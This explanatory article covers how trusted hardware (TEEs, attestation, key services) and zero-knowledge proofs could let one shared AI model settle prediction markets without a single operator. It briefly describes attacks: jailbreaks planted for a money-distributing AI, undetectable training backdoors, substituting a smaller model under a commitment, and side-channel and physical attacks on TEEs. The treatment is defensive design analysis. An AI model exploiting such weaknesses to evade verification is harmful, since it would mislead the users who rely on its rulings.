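# Trusted hardware and cryptographic verification for a shared AI with no single operator

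## What it means to share one AI that no single party runs

A shared AI is one artificial intelligence model whose outputs many separate applications act on. A betting market might use it to decide whether an event took place, a payment contract to decide whether a supplier delivered, and an identity service to check a face against a passport. The model consists of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Running those weights on an input to get an output is called inference, and the operator is whoever owns or runs the machines that do this. In most commercial services the operator is a single company, so an application that trusts the model also has to trust the company. In January 2024 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a "singleton", a single trusted AI that applications could rely on and that would have no central owner.

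### Blockchains, contracts and oracles

Most proposals for a shared AI rely on a blockchain, a public record that people can add to but nobody can delete from. Many computers keep copies and agree on the order of new entries. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers from several universities and blockchain companies, compares a blockchain to a bulletin board. Each entry carries a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check with the matching public key.

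A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves money or changes records by fixed rules. Every computer that checks the chain reruns the program, which makes the result hard to falsify but makes it far too expensive to run a large AI model there. A DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation) uses such contracts to govern itself. Members vote, usually with more votes for those who hold more of its tokens, and the blockchain records and carries out the decision.

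Smart contracts cannot fetch facts from outside the network. If one of them queried a news site, the computers rerunning it at different moments might get different replies and no longer agree. Contracts instead get outside facts from a service called an oracle. An oracle can confirm where a fact came from, but not whether it is true. In an example from Allen and colleagues, an oracle can confirm that a weather report came from a particular website, but the report may still be wrong about the rain in New York.

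A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one of a model's billions of weights changes the hash. Publishing a hash is a simple form of commitment, a short published value that prevents anyone from later changing hidden data without being noticed. An operator can commit to a model's weights this way without showing them to anyone.

### Buterin's case for a singleton

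Buterin's post, *The promise and challenges of crypto + AI applications*, sorts the combinations of AI and blockchains by the part that the AI plays in a "game", meaning a system of rules and incentives:

- The AI can be a player, such as a bot that trades in a prediction market. He thought this the most workable use.
- It can be an interface, for instance an assistant in a digital wallet that warns its user of a scam. He saw high potential here, with risks.
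- It can supply the rules, as when a contract or a DAO calls on a model to decide who gets paid. His advice was to tread very carefully.
- It can be the objective, where people set up blockchains and DAOs in order to build and maintain an AI for others to use. He called this longer-term but intriguing.

The singleton belongs where a model supplies the rules or is itself the objective, and Buterin ranked it as the hardest application to get right. The reason lies largely in where mistakes land. A bad trading bot loses its owner's money and better bots take over its trades. A model inside the rules has no competitor to correct it, and everyone under those rules bears its errors. Its builders also depend on many assumptions at once, about the cryptography, the training data and the model's resistance to trickery, and he warned that these could fail in many ways. (One difficulty is a dilemma: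 attackers can rehearse against an open model, while users have to take a hidden one on faith.)

He still wanted it, for two reasons. Many people would value an AI that they didn't have to suspect of bias or of cheating them. A singleton could also have a kill switch and limits on malicious queries, without the concentration of power that he saw in more mainstream approaches to AI safety. Whether a system with no single operator could use such a switch depends on how it is governed.

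His tone has since grown more cautious. On 13 September 2025, in a post reproduced in ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto*, he called naive "AI governance" a bad idea. If an AI hands out money, he argued, people will plant jailbreaks, texts that make a model ignore its instructions, wherever it might read them. The Daily Hodl (2025) reported his alternative: an open market where anyone can contribute a model, outsiders can check the models, and a human jury evaluates them. This moves the final say away from any single model, though it does not retract his earlier view. In August 2026, Allen and colleagues still described the combination of AI and blockchains as being in its "very early stages".

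### One judge for 200 markets

Prediction markets offer the clearest case for wanting such a judge. Traders usually buy a contract that pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so someone has to declare what happened. Polymarket, which handled over $33 billion in trades in 2025, leaves this to an oracle named UMA. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the procedure. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. The answer stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. Around 1.5% of proposals draw an objection, and holders of UMA's token then vote, which takes another two to four days.

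Disputed markets on Polymarket, though a small share, had about $972 million in trading volume, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). A market on whether Ukraine's president had worn a "suit" drew more than $200 million in trading. The vote came out as "No", and angry traders blamed subjective interpretation and concentrated voting power, though UMA's co-founder rejected the charge of manipulation. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran was in dispute because an interim agreement might not meet the contract's requirement of a "permanent" peace (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). A month later, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation.

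The closest thing to a worked-out replacement is *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, a January 2026 essay by the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, published by the crypto venture investor a16z crypto. Before trading starts, whoever opens a market would record on the blockchain the exact model and prompt, and the sources the model may consult. Traders could avoid markets whose set-up they dislike. After the event, the model would run with that prompt, and its output would decide who gets paid. Hall's main argument is that the model owns no tokens and has no bet on the outcome. He concedes that models make mistakes but thinks traders can price in a model's known quirks, so that it matters more for the model to be predictable than to be perfect.

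This last step is weaker than it looks, because a price that allows for a model's quirks mixes the chance of the event with guesses about the ruling, which is Hall's own complaint about bad settlement. The proposal also identifies the model by a dated version name, which is not a commitment to specific weights. If a company serves the model, traders have only the company's word that the named version produced the ruling.

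Suppose one model settles 200 prediction markets of $50,000 each. In this invented example, which is modest next to the real disputes, $10 million depends on one set of weights and on whatever arrangement of machines runs them.

### Five things an application needs

To begin with, each market needs to know that the right model ran correctly. Allen and colleagues put this as an equation, output = program(input). Here the program is the committed weights together with the prompt, and the input is the question with whatever evidence the model receives. A dishonest operator could break the equation by substituting a cheaper model, editing the answer or swapping a document. Three methods aim at this need:

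- A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, or a virtual machine under its protection, whose purpose is to keep code and data safe from the machine's operator. The hardware signs a statement, an attestation, of which code it loaded.
- A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about its hidden inputs.
- Optimistic verification accepts an answer unless someone challenges it in time, and recomputes it if they do. A cheating operator loses a deposit, its stake.

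Secrecy is a separate matter. The questions in the 200 markets are public, but the same model might also process passports or invoices, and the owner of the weights may want to keep them private. A blockchain doesn't provide secrecy because its contents are public by default. TEEs are also designed to provide it, as are multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result together without seeing each other's data, and homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it. Zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights from whoever checks the proof, but ordinarily the machine that makes the proof holds them in full.

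A correct and confidential model is still useless if no answer arrives on settlement day. Availability also fails if the operators serve 199 markets and ignore the last one. A proof can verify an answer but can't ensure that one arrives. Having many independent operators hold copies of the model addresses this problem, along with logging requests on a blockchain so that everyone can see which ones went unanswered. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has run for well over a decade without a major outage, while some other chains have stopped repeatedly. However, more copies of the model mean more places where someone might steal its weights.

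A shared AI also needs rules for changing its model. A trader who bought in March based on one model has a fair complaint if a different model settles the bet in June, but a model that can never be replaced keeps its faults permanently. A cryptographic commitment exposes an unannounced swap but doesn't determine who may order an announced one. DAO votes are meant to settle that question, as are key committees, groups that hold a secret key in pieces so that a set number of members must act together to use it.

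The remaining requirement is good judgement, which no check on execution can supply. A proof that the committed model produced "Yes" is just as valid when the right answer was "No". Allen and colleagues point out that a hash of the weights establishes which model someone used, but that knowing which model it was is not a reason to trust it. Even with full access to the weights, there is no generally effective way to find a backdoor, a hidden flaw that someone planted in training. Good judgement has to come from testing the model and from people or other models that can overrule it.

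Two studies have tested how well AI models settle prediction markets. Wen and colleagues gave five models 259 disputed Polymarket markets, with web searches limited to what was available before the token holders' decision. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's final ruling in 89.58% of cases. Critics dispute UMA's rulings, so the model was not necessarily wrong about the other 27 markets. Kota used a less disputed standard, 1,189 questions already settled by staff at Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. The best single model matched Kalshi on 82.42% of them. At that rate, about 35 of the 200 markets would pay the wrong side, a total of roughly $1.76 million, even if every computation were correct and every signature valid. Kota's models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones should do better. Accuracy also varied by subject, from above 92% on sports and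 finance to below 67% on companies and cryptocurrency, so the number of wrong payouts would depend heavily on the mix of markets.

### A company's API, or a model of one's own

The 200 markets have two simpler options. They could send their questions to an AI company through its API, the interface that lets one firm's software use another's, or each market could run a model itself.

| Need | Company API | Each application runs its own model | Shared AI with no single operator |
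|---|---|---|---|
| Right model, run correctly | Users take the company's word | The owner can check; its users take the owner's word | Anyone can check an attestation or proof, or recompute the answer |
| Secrecy | The company sees the prompts and keeps the weights | Prompts stay in-house; the owner needs a copy of the weights | Hardware or cryptography has to hide both from the operators |
| Availability | One company can fail or refuse | A failure stops one application | A few operators can fail; a fault in the common system stops everyone |
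| Controlled changes | The company decides | Each owner decides | Votes or key committees decide |
| Good judgement | Depends on the model | Varies from one application to the next | Depends on the model, and its errors reach every application |

Enthusiasts for decentralisation tend to underestimate the API as a competitor. It is easy to use, offers access to the best closed models, and gives users someone to hold responsible. Kota similarly credits Kalshi's in-house settlement team with speed and clear accountability, though relying on it means trusting a single entity.

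Separate models would remove the common point of failure, but traders would have 200 set-ups to inspect, each controlled by a market owner who may have an interest in the result. Hall adds that if every market names a different model and prompt, traders cannot easily compare contracts, and the money is spread thinly across them.

Separate models also err less independently than one might hope. When Kota had three models from different developers vote, accuracy rose only one percentage point above the best model's, to 83.43%, because the models tended to fail on the same questions (the correlations between their errors ran from 0.529 to 0.689). All three read identical evidence, which probably made their errors more alike, so models that did their own searching might differ more. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to about 76%, as confident wrong answers displaced correct ones. Disagreement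 was more useful as a sign that a question needed human review. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of questions, and on those they were right 97.87% of the time. In the invented example, that would mean settling 94 markets automatically, about two of them wrongly, and sending 106 to human arbitrators.

Sharing a model changes the incentives for deliberate attack most. If an attack costs $100,000, rigging one market's private model is not worthwhile, because the attacker can gain at most the $50,000 in that market. Spending the same $100,000 to attack the shared model could give the attacker control over $10 million.

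## How trusted hardware is designed to protect a shared AI

If one model decides who gets $10 million, its operator has a strong temptation to interfere and the easiest access. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to remove that access. The operator still owns the machine and can switch it off, but should be unable to read or alter what the model is doing. TEE designers promise this only under listed assumptions, and researchers have broken memory encryption in the laboratory, so the guarantees are best read as descriptions of what the hardware is intended to do.

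### Keeping the operator out of memory

A customer who rents a computer in a data centre usually gets a virtual machine, one of several that share the same hardware. A program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them, and it can normally read and change everything in their memory. An operator who controls the hypervisor could copy a shared AI's weights, read each question and rewrite each verdict.

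Intel's older TEE, SGX, shields a single program, called an enclave, from the rest of the machine. In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) blame SGX's limited adoption on difficult development, poor compatibility with existing software and slow performance. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine instead, so a developer can run an ordinary operating system and AI software inside it with few changes. But this puts far more code inside the protected area, and any of it may contain a bug.

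*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version. When a protected virtual machine starts, a small separate processor on the chip generates a random encryption key for it. The memory controller encrypts data going to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns. Data stays unencrypted inside the processor package because encrypting it there would be too slow. The hypervisor never receives the key, so it can read only encrypted data. TDX also gives each virtual machine its own key.

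Encryption alone doesn't stop the hypervisor from replacing a page of memory with an older encrypted copy. The hypervisor controls which physical memory each address maps to, so it could do this without being able to read the page, and the model might then rule on outdated evidence. To prevent this, AMD uses a table with one entry for every 4-kilobyte page, recording which virtual machine owns the page and at what address it belongs. The processor checks the table whenever the virtual machine uses a private page. The virtual machine should then either read what it last wrote or get an error, in which case it should shut down.

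*Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes two levels of memory protection that Intel offers. The basic level marks each small block of memory with an ownership bit, which changes if outside software writes to the block. The stronger level adds a 28-bit authentication code, which can also expose physical tampering. Neither protects against someone who physically restores an earlier state of the memory.

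### From a measurement to a signed report

A distant client can't see whether any of this protection is switched on, or what code is running behind it. Attestation is meant to settle both questions, and it begins with a measurement, which is a hash of the code. AMD's chip updates a running value for each page it loads at launch:

new value = SHA-384(old value, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

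SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each hash depends on the one before it, so loading the same pages in a different order produces a different final value. TDX has one register for the firmware that starts the virtual machine and four more for software that loads afterwards. Software can add to these four registers but can't overwrite them, because the chip always hashes the new entry together with the old value.

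AMD's launch measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and its start-up settings. It doesn't cover anything loaded later from a disk or network, which would normally include a shared AI's weights. The measured code therefore has to hash the weights itself and stop if the hash doesn't match the public commitment. The client relies on the hardware to check this code and on the code to check the weights.

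The code then requests a report of the measurements from the chip and can add 64 bytes of its choice. On an Intel machine, the processor first protects the report with a key that works only on that machine. A special SGX enclave checks the report and signs it with an attestation key. A second key, specific to the hardware, certifies the attestation key, and Intel certifies the second key. *SoK* (2025), a survey of protected virtual machines in public clouds, describes the same chain. TDX thus depends on SGX, an older technology, for its signatures, so a flaw in SGX could undermine TDX.

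AMD's security processor signs the report directly. It calculates its signing key from a secret built into the chip and the version of the chip's firmware, so a firmware update produces a new key and clients can reject reports from versions with known flaws. AMD's root key stands at the top of the chain. (Researchers have since extracted the secret from one generation of these chips, which would let an attacker forge reports.)

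A careful client follows the signatures up to a copy of the maker's root certificate that it already holds, and checks that no certificate along the way has been revoked. It also checks that debugging is off and the firmware is recent enough. Finally, it compares the measurement with the expected value. A match confirms the code's identity but doesn't show that the code behaves well, as Asad and colleagues stress, and a report from launch can't rule out a later break-in.

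Establishing the expected value is difficult because the chip measures compiled code, while auditors read source code. To match a measurement to the source, anyone who compiles it must get exactly the same file, since even a different timestamp in the file changes the hash.

### Adding the GPU

Most of a large model's computation runs on GPUs, processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. NVIDIA added a confidential mode with the H100, part of its Hopper generation. The mode requires a virtual machine, protected by TDX, SEV-SNP or something similar, to send the GPU its work.

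NVIDIA has published only a broad outline of the design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out the rest from patents, NVIDIA's open-source code and experiments at IBM and Ohio State University. At start-up, the GPU accepts only firmware with NVIDIA's signature. The GPU and the driver inside the virtual machine then agree on a secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. A firewall blocks the operator from most of the GPU's control registers and from the protected part of its memory. Data passes between the CPU and the GPU through ordinary memory that the operator can see, so the sender encrypts it first. The data is unencrypted in the GPU's own memory because the GPU couldn't compute on it otherwise.

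The GPU has its own attestation. The virtual machine sends it a random number, and the GPU returns a signed report that includes the number and 64 measurement records for its firmware and settings. The signature traces back to a key that NVIDIA built into the chip. The virtual machine checks for revoked certificates, compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and only then lets the GPU start work.

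The client has no direct view of the GPU. In the simplest solution, the measured code checks the GPU and stops if something is wrong. The client knows the hash of that code, so it can rely on the code to have made the check. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) goes further and binds the GPU's evidence into the statement that the Intel machine signs, so the client can examine both. In the EnclaveX system of Schambach and colleagues, a separate service holds the decryption keys and releases them only after it receives valid reports from both processors.

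Gu and colleagues tested the H100's protections as an attacker in control of the host machine would. They read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's register space. With the confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what most registers do. Commands to the GPU's control processor were encrypted, but the queue information around them was not, and an attacker might be able to repeat, reorder or drop commands by altering it. How long large transfers took also revealed something about their size.

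None of these leaks exposed weights or prompts. But the study could not establish how the GPU protects them in transit, which is the most important issue in the study for a shared AI. Weights and user data travel through CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running calculations on its GPUs, and the relevant parts are closed source. The researchers saw CUDA fetch encryption keys but had to infer the rest, which they call "reasoned speculation". They also could not tell which of two security engines in the GPU produces the attestation, because an NVIDIA talk named one and the patents named the other. This gap is harmless because users have to trust both engines anyway.

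The tests used a single GPU, whereas the largest models need several. On Hopper machines, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and each GPU but leaves the fast links between GPUs unencrypted to save time. Gu and colleagues expected the next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt those links, so anyone joining a shared AI would need to know which generation its operators use.

### One request, step by step

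Suppose one of the 200 markets is about whether a manufacturer met a delivery deadline, and part of the evidence is a confidential invoice. The market's software is the client.

1. The client sends the service a fresh random number.
2. Inside the protected virtual machine, the service generates a pair of keys, one public and one private. It puts a hash of the public key and the client's number into the 64 free bytes and asks the chip for a signed report. (With 32 bytes each, they fit exactly.)
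3. The client checks the report as described above and looks for the measurement on a public list of approved code. The random number shows that the report is new. The hash shows that the public key belongs to the attested machine. Without it, an operator could forward a genuine report from an honest machine while reading the traffic on a different one.
4. The client uses the key to open an encrypted connection and sends the question and the invoice. The operator passes along data that it can't read.
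5. The virtual machine decrypts the case and encrypts it again for the GPU. The model produces a verdict, which returns the same way.
6. The service signs a record that contains the verdict together with hashes of the question, the evidence and the weights. The client checks the signature and passes the record to the smart contract that holds the bets.

The contract now has to recognise the key behind that last signature. If the key exists on only one machine, it disappears when the owner unplugs the machine, and the markets have to start again with another key.

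### From one machine to a service

Storage is also a problem because SGX derives its storage keys from a secret in the individual chip, so no other machine can decrypt the data, even with identical code. Attestation also doesn't stop an owner from loading different code later. In *Dstack*, Zhou, Wang and Yin (2025) present a system designed to address all of these problems. Their company, Phala Network, and another provider, NEAR AI, run their services on dstack. The software is open source and works with TEEs from different makers. *Towards Decentralized Trust and Governance for SSI-Compliant EUDI Wallets* (2026), an outside comparison, describes it as more application-oriented than general platforms such as Confidential Containers.

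The public list of approved code is stored on a blockchain. Each application has its own smart contract, which records the hashes of the versions the application may run and the rules for approving new ones. Another contract governs the key service, a group of computers that supply secret keys to all the applications. These computers also run their code in TEEs, and anyone can compare that code with a hash on the blockchain.

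When an operator starts a machine for the shared AI, the hardware measures the firmware, the firmware measures the core of the operating system, and so on up to the application. The machine then requests its keys from the key service, which checks the attestation and looks up the code's hash in the contract. If the hash is there, the key service sends the keys the machine needs to decrypt stored data and sign its results. An operator can still run other code, but that code can't decrypt the data or sign as the service.

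According to Zhou and colleagues, a smart contract can't verify a hardware report by itself. The key service therefore verifies the report and certifies the application's signing key, so the contract can check the application's signatures. The key stays the same when the application moves to another machine.

All the application keys derive from one root key, which dstack can store in two ways. In the simple version, every computer in the key service has a full copy. The service can recover as long as one computer survives, but a thief needs to break into only one. The other version makes the group a true key committee by splitting the root key into pieces with Shamir's secret sharing, in which fewer pieces than a set threshold reveal nothing about the key. With five members and a threshold of three, for example, the root key would stay secret after two break-ins, but three simultaneous failures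 would stop the service. The members can regularly replace their pieces without changing the root key. If they suspect that someone has stolen the root key, they can create a new one and keep both valid for a while so that applications can re-encrypt their data.

To replace the code, the developers must publish the new version and submit its hash to the application's contract. Designated people then sign their approval on the blockchain, or a DAO votes. Once there are enough approvals, the contract adds the hash, and the key service starts supplying keys to machines that run the new version. The hardware enforces whatever is approved, even if the decision is a bad one. If the measured code specifies which weights it accepts, a new model has to go through the same process, and traders can watch it happen.

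Because the keys no longer depend on one chip, different owners in different places can run replicas of the shared AI. Any replica can answer the 200 markets, and if one owner shuts theirs down, the others carry on. But the replicas are less independent than the word "decentralised" may suggest, because the key service gives every approved machine the same full signing key. An attacker who extracts it from one replica can forge verdicts for all 200 markets, and splitting the root key among a committee doesn't prevent this. A safer set-up would give each replica its own signing key and have the contracts wait until several replicas agree. Zhou and colleagues list comparing results from several machines as a way to detect a compromised TEE, but they leave detection largely outside their design and call it a fundamental challenge.

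Clients can also weaken the scheme by delegating verification for convenience. By default, dstack's users rely on a gateway, itself an attested program, to check the application for them. They can inspect the reports themselves, and probably should when a market has $50,000 at stake.

The approved code must also keep out its own administrators. Many cloud services use a management program called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a protected virtual machine and inspect its contents while the hardware protection remains intact. EnclaveX therefore gives the keys only to the attested application and disables the usual ways of copying its memory. Zhou and colleagues instead use a stripped-down operating system that is supposed to have no administrator access.

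### Attesting how a model was made

The signed statements described so far identify the code and the weights, but not where the weights came from. PAL\*M, a system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, extends attestation to training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), testing and individual answers. For each operation, measured code inside the TEE hashes the inputs and outputs, and the hardware signs a statement that includes these hashes. The statement for a single answer covers the question, the weights, the response and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbers.

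Training data is harder to handle. The collections are often too large for protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the operator controls. An operator could present harmless records for inspection and swap them before the model reads them. PAL\*M avoids this by hashing every record at the moment of use. Training usually draws records in random order, though, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time. PAL\*M therefore uses a multiset hash, which multiplies the hashes of the individual records:

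H = h(b₁)^m₁ × h(b₂)^m₂ × … (mod p)

Here each b is a record joined to its position number, m is the number of times the code read it, and p is a very large prime. A product is the same in any order, so the random order of sampling doesn't affect the result. The position number reveals when an operator delivers record 7 though the code requested record 3.

These statements can be chained, because each operation's output is the next one's input. A market could use such a chain as evidence that the weights now settling its bets came from a known fine-tuning run and reached a certain score on a fixed test, such as the 1,189 Kalshi questions that Kota used. This seems more useful to a trader than a hash of the weights alone. Chantasantitam and colleagues also modelled their protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for possible attacks, and confirmed that the protocol's security goals hold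 under their assumptions.

A hash identifies a dataset but doesn't show whether someone poisoned it, so the client still needs a trusted party to publish reference values. The study's full training run used GPT-2, a 2019 model with only 124 million weights, while the newer models, with four to eight billion, received only fine-tuning. Attesting training spread over many machines, the normal way to build a large model, remains future work. A developer also can't attest past training on ordinary hardware, so if a shared AI starts from existing open weights, its attested history would begin on the day its builders adopted them. Hashing added 28 seconds to a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B, which took 43 seconds instead of 15, but only 29 seconds to a session of 50 questions, which took 256 instead of 227.

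### What the designers exclude

The designs agree that they can't keep a machine running. The operator controls the electricity, the network connection and the processor time. Replicas can make up for this if enough of their owners are honest and awake. On physical attacks the documents differ:

| Design | Physical attacks that count as threats | Physical attacks left out |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Tapping the connection to memory | Inducing faults; there is also no defence against physically restoring old memory contents |
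| AMD SEV-SNP | Reading stolen memory modules | Tapping the memory connection of a running machine, inducing faults, opening the chip |
| NVIDIA's confidential mode | Tapping the link between CPU and GPU, removing the GPU | Opening the chip package to reach its wiring or memory |
| EnclaveX | Probing memory | None named |
| PAL\*M | None | All, including taps on memory and swapped GPUs |

EnclaveX and PAL\*M both run on TDX and NVIDIA GPUs, but their teams chose to promise different protection. Schambach and colleagues say EnclaveX withstands memory probing, while Chantasantitam and colleagues rule it out of scope for PAL\*M. A buyer who reads only that a service "uses TEEs" can't tell whether the service is meant to resist memory probing.

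Another common exclusion is side-channel attacks, which infer secrets indirectly, for instance from timing or from traces in memory that programs share. AMD has closed some side channels on newer chips. For example, one feature hides even the encrypted data from the hypervisor, which could otherwise infer information by watching that data change. Other side channels remain, and most system designers leave them to separate defences.

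Every design also depends on the chip makers, because clients need Intel, AMD or NVIDIA for certificates and lists of revoked keys. Even if a shared AI's replicas have a hundred different owners, every signature can still trace back to a single company. Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as exchanging trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". Zhou and colleagues warn that manufacturers could use their position for censorship or control.

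The exclusion of physical attacks matters most for a shared AI. AMD's model relies on whoever houses the running machine not to tamper with the hardware, even though that party's software is untrusted. This is reasonable for a large cloud company with guards, contracts and a reputation to lose, but not for an anonymous operator who can open the server at home and has a share in the $10 million. A network could admit only machines in data centres it has reason to trust, but it would have to decide which ones those are, and attestation reports of the kind described here don't show where a machine is located.

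## What cryptographic proofs and split computation guarantee

A cryptographic proof of a false verdict should fail even if an operator at home can probe the server's memory, because the check relies on mathematics rather than the chip. The operator does need to see the weights and the question to make the proof. Multi-party computation (MPC) and homomorphic encryption are designed to hide both even from the operator, but by themselves they don't prove to an outsider that the answer is right.

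### The exact claim

In the usual design, which Gong, Liu and Li (2026) describe in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, four things are public: the model's architecture (the size and arrangement of its layers), the input x, the output y and a commitment to the weights. The weights stay hidden. A valid proof establishes this claim:

*Some weights exist that match the published commitment, and the declared architecture, run on those weights, turns x into y.*

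For one of the 200 markets, x would be the prompt with the question and the evidence, and y would be the verdict. The claim ties the verdict to whatever weights the operator committed to, but it doesn't identify which known model they come from. Gong and colleagues exploit this to pass off a small model as a large one. If the weights are open, anyone can recompute the commitment and see which model it belongs to.

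Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, list the properties such a proof needs besides zero knowledge. Completeness means an honest operator can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a false claim passes only with negligible probability. A proof should also be succinct, so checking it takes much less work than running the model.

Vendors use the label "zk" loosely. Allen and colleagues point out that many blockchain systems with "zk" in their names process public transactions and rely only on the proofs' succinctness. Developers who need to keep weights secret therefore have to check whether a product's proofs hide them.

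### A model made of whole numbers

Language models normally calculate with floating-point numbers, which the hardware rounds after each step, so the result can depend on the order of the additions and on how many requests the GPU handles at once. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one changed token (a word or part of a word) alters every later token in the reply. A proof needs an exact function, so builders convert the model to whole numbers. They multiply each weight by a fixed scale, round the result and work modulo a prime number p, keeping only the remainder after division by p. With a scale of 10 and p = 101, a weight of 0.7 becomes 7. A weight of −0.3 scales to −3, which becomes 98 because −3 + 101 = 98.

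Because the proofs use remainders, an operator could replace the correct number with another that has the same remainder. For example, 19 and 120 are the same modulo 101. The earlier systems zkLLM and zkGPT avoid this by using primes far larger than any number in the model. Sable uses a 31-bit prime, which is faster on ordinary chips, but its proofs have to include limits that keep every value below the prime. The margin is small, since a sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of the prime.

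Rounding also produces a slightly different model. On a standard collection of Wikipedia text, Solberg's whole-number version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The effect was smaller on tests of knowledge and arithmetic, where whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. A market's rulings would come from the whole-number version, so the market's builders should test that version, and traders can't assume that its rulings would match those of the better-known original.

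### Checking a product without repeating it

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an operator has multiplied

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and claims that the product is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. A client can check this without multiplying the matrices. It picks a random vector, say (1, 2), and multiplies both sides by it:

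- B × (1, 2) = (5 + 12, 7 + 16) = (17, 23), and A × (17, 23) = (17 + 46, 51 + 92) = (63, 143).
- C × (1, 2) = (19 + 44, 43 + 100) = (63, 143).

The two sides match. If the operator changes the 50 to 51, the second line gives (63, 145) and the client rejects the answer.

Some errors would pass the check with this vector. A bottom row of (45, 49) also gives 143, because the two mistakes cancel. The client must therefore choose the vector at random, and only after the operator has fixed its answer. If the client draws each entry at random modulo 101, any given wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1 in 101. This is the soundness error, the highest chance that a false claim passes. Ten independent checks would reduce it to about 1 in 10²⁰, and a large enough prime would do the same in a single check.

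This check saves more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

### The sumcheck protocol

The client in this example needs to see both matrices in full. That is impossible if the weights are secret, and too expensive for a smart contract even if they are public. The sumcheck protocol, published by Carsten Lund and colleagues in 1992, reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single point.

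It first turns each matrix into a formula that also works between and beyond its rows. Number the rows of A as 0 and 1, and define row q as (1 − q) × row 0 + q × row 1. Setting q to 0 or 1 gives the original rows, but q = 2 gives a new one, (5, 6). Columns work the same way. Now the client picks a random position, say row 2 and column 3, where the formula for C gives 100. If C really is the product of A and B, then row 2 of A times column 3 of B must also give 100. Column 3 of B is (8, 10), and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 is indeed 100. To prove this without showing the matrices, the two sides proceed as follows:

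1. The operator sends a formula for the terms of the sum, g(X) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 2X² + 18X + 40.
2. The client checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The client picks another random number, say 2, and calculates g(2) = 84.
4. What remains is one value from A and one from B, at the position the client just chose. Here they are 7 and 12, and 7 × 12 = 84.

With 51 in place of 50, the formula for C would give 106 at that position. The true g adds up to 100, so the operator would have to send a false one. Two different quadratic formulas agree at at most two points, so at least 99 of the 101 possible choices in step 3 would expose the lie.

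A sum with 4,096 terms takes 12 such rounds, since each round halves the number of terms. Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017), in *SafetyNets*, give the soundness error as

(number of rounds × degree of the formula) / p

With 12 rounds, quadratic formulas and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, the chance of accepting a wrong result is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Matrix size affects this chance only through the number of rounds, so a much larger model is hardly less secure.

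The client must also check the two leftover values. If B is the previous layer's output, the client treats its value as a new claim and runs the protocol on that layer. The proof works backwards in this way from the verdict to the prompt, which the client knows and can check directly. A false claim about the verdict forces the operator to make another false claim one layer earlier, and so on, until one of the claims contradicts the prompt or the weights.

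Checking an ordinary hash of the weights would require publishing all of them. A polynomial commitment instead lets the operator reveal the formula's value at one point, with evidence that the value belongs to the committed weights. zkLLMPoT's design adds a random blinding term to each row's commitment so that someone who guesses a row of weights can't confirm the guess by recomputing the commitment.

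That design depends on the discrete logarithm problem, which a large quantum computer could solve. Sable instead relies on error-correcting codes and hashes, as does FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects this approach to withstand quantum computers.

### Lookup tables

Sumcheck handles additions and multiplications, but a language model also uses other functions, such as softmax, which uses exponentials to turn scores into probabilities. Modern proof systems put the inputs and outputs of such a function in a public table. The operator then proves that every input-output pair the model used is in the table.

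Liang and colleagues describe a common way to do this. A random number first merges each pair into a single number. Suppose that the model used the table entry 3 twice and the entry 5 once. For a random β, the following equation holds:

1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 5) = 2/(β + 3) + 1/(β + 5)

The left side has one term for each use, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry is used. If the operator uses a pair that isn't in the table, the left side gains a term that nothing on the right can match, and the equation fails for almost every β. Both sides are sums, so sumcheck can verify them. The client has to build the table itself, because otherwise the operator could change the function by changing the table.

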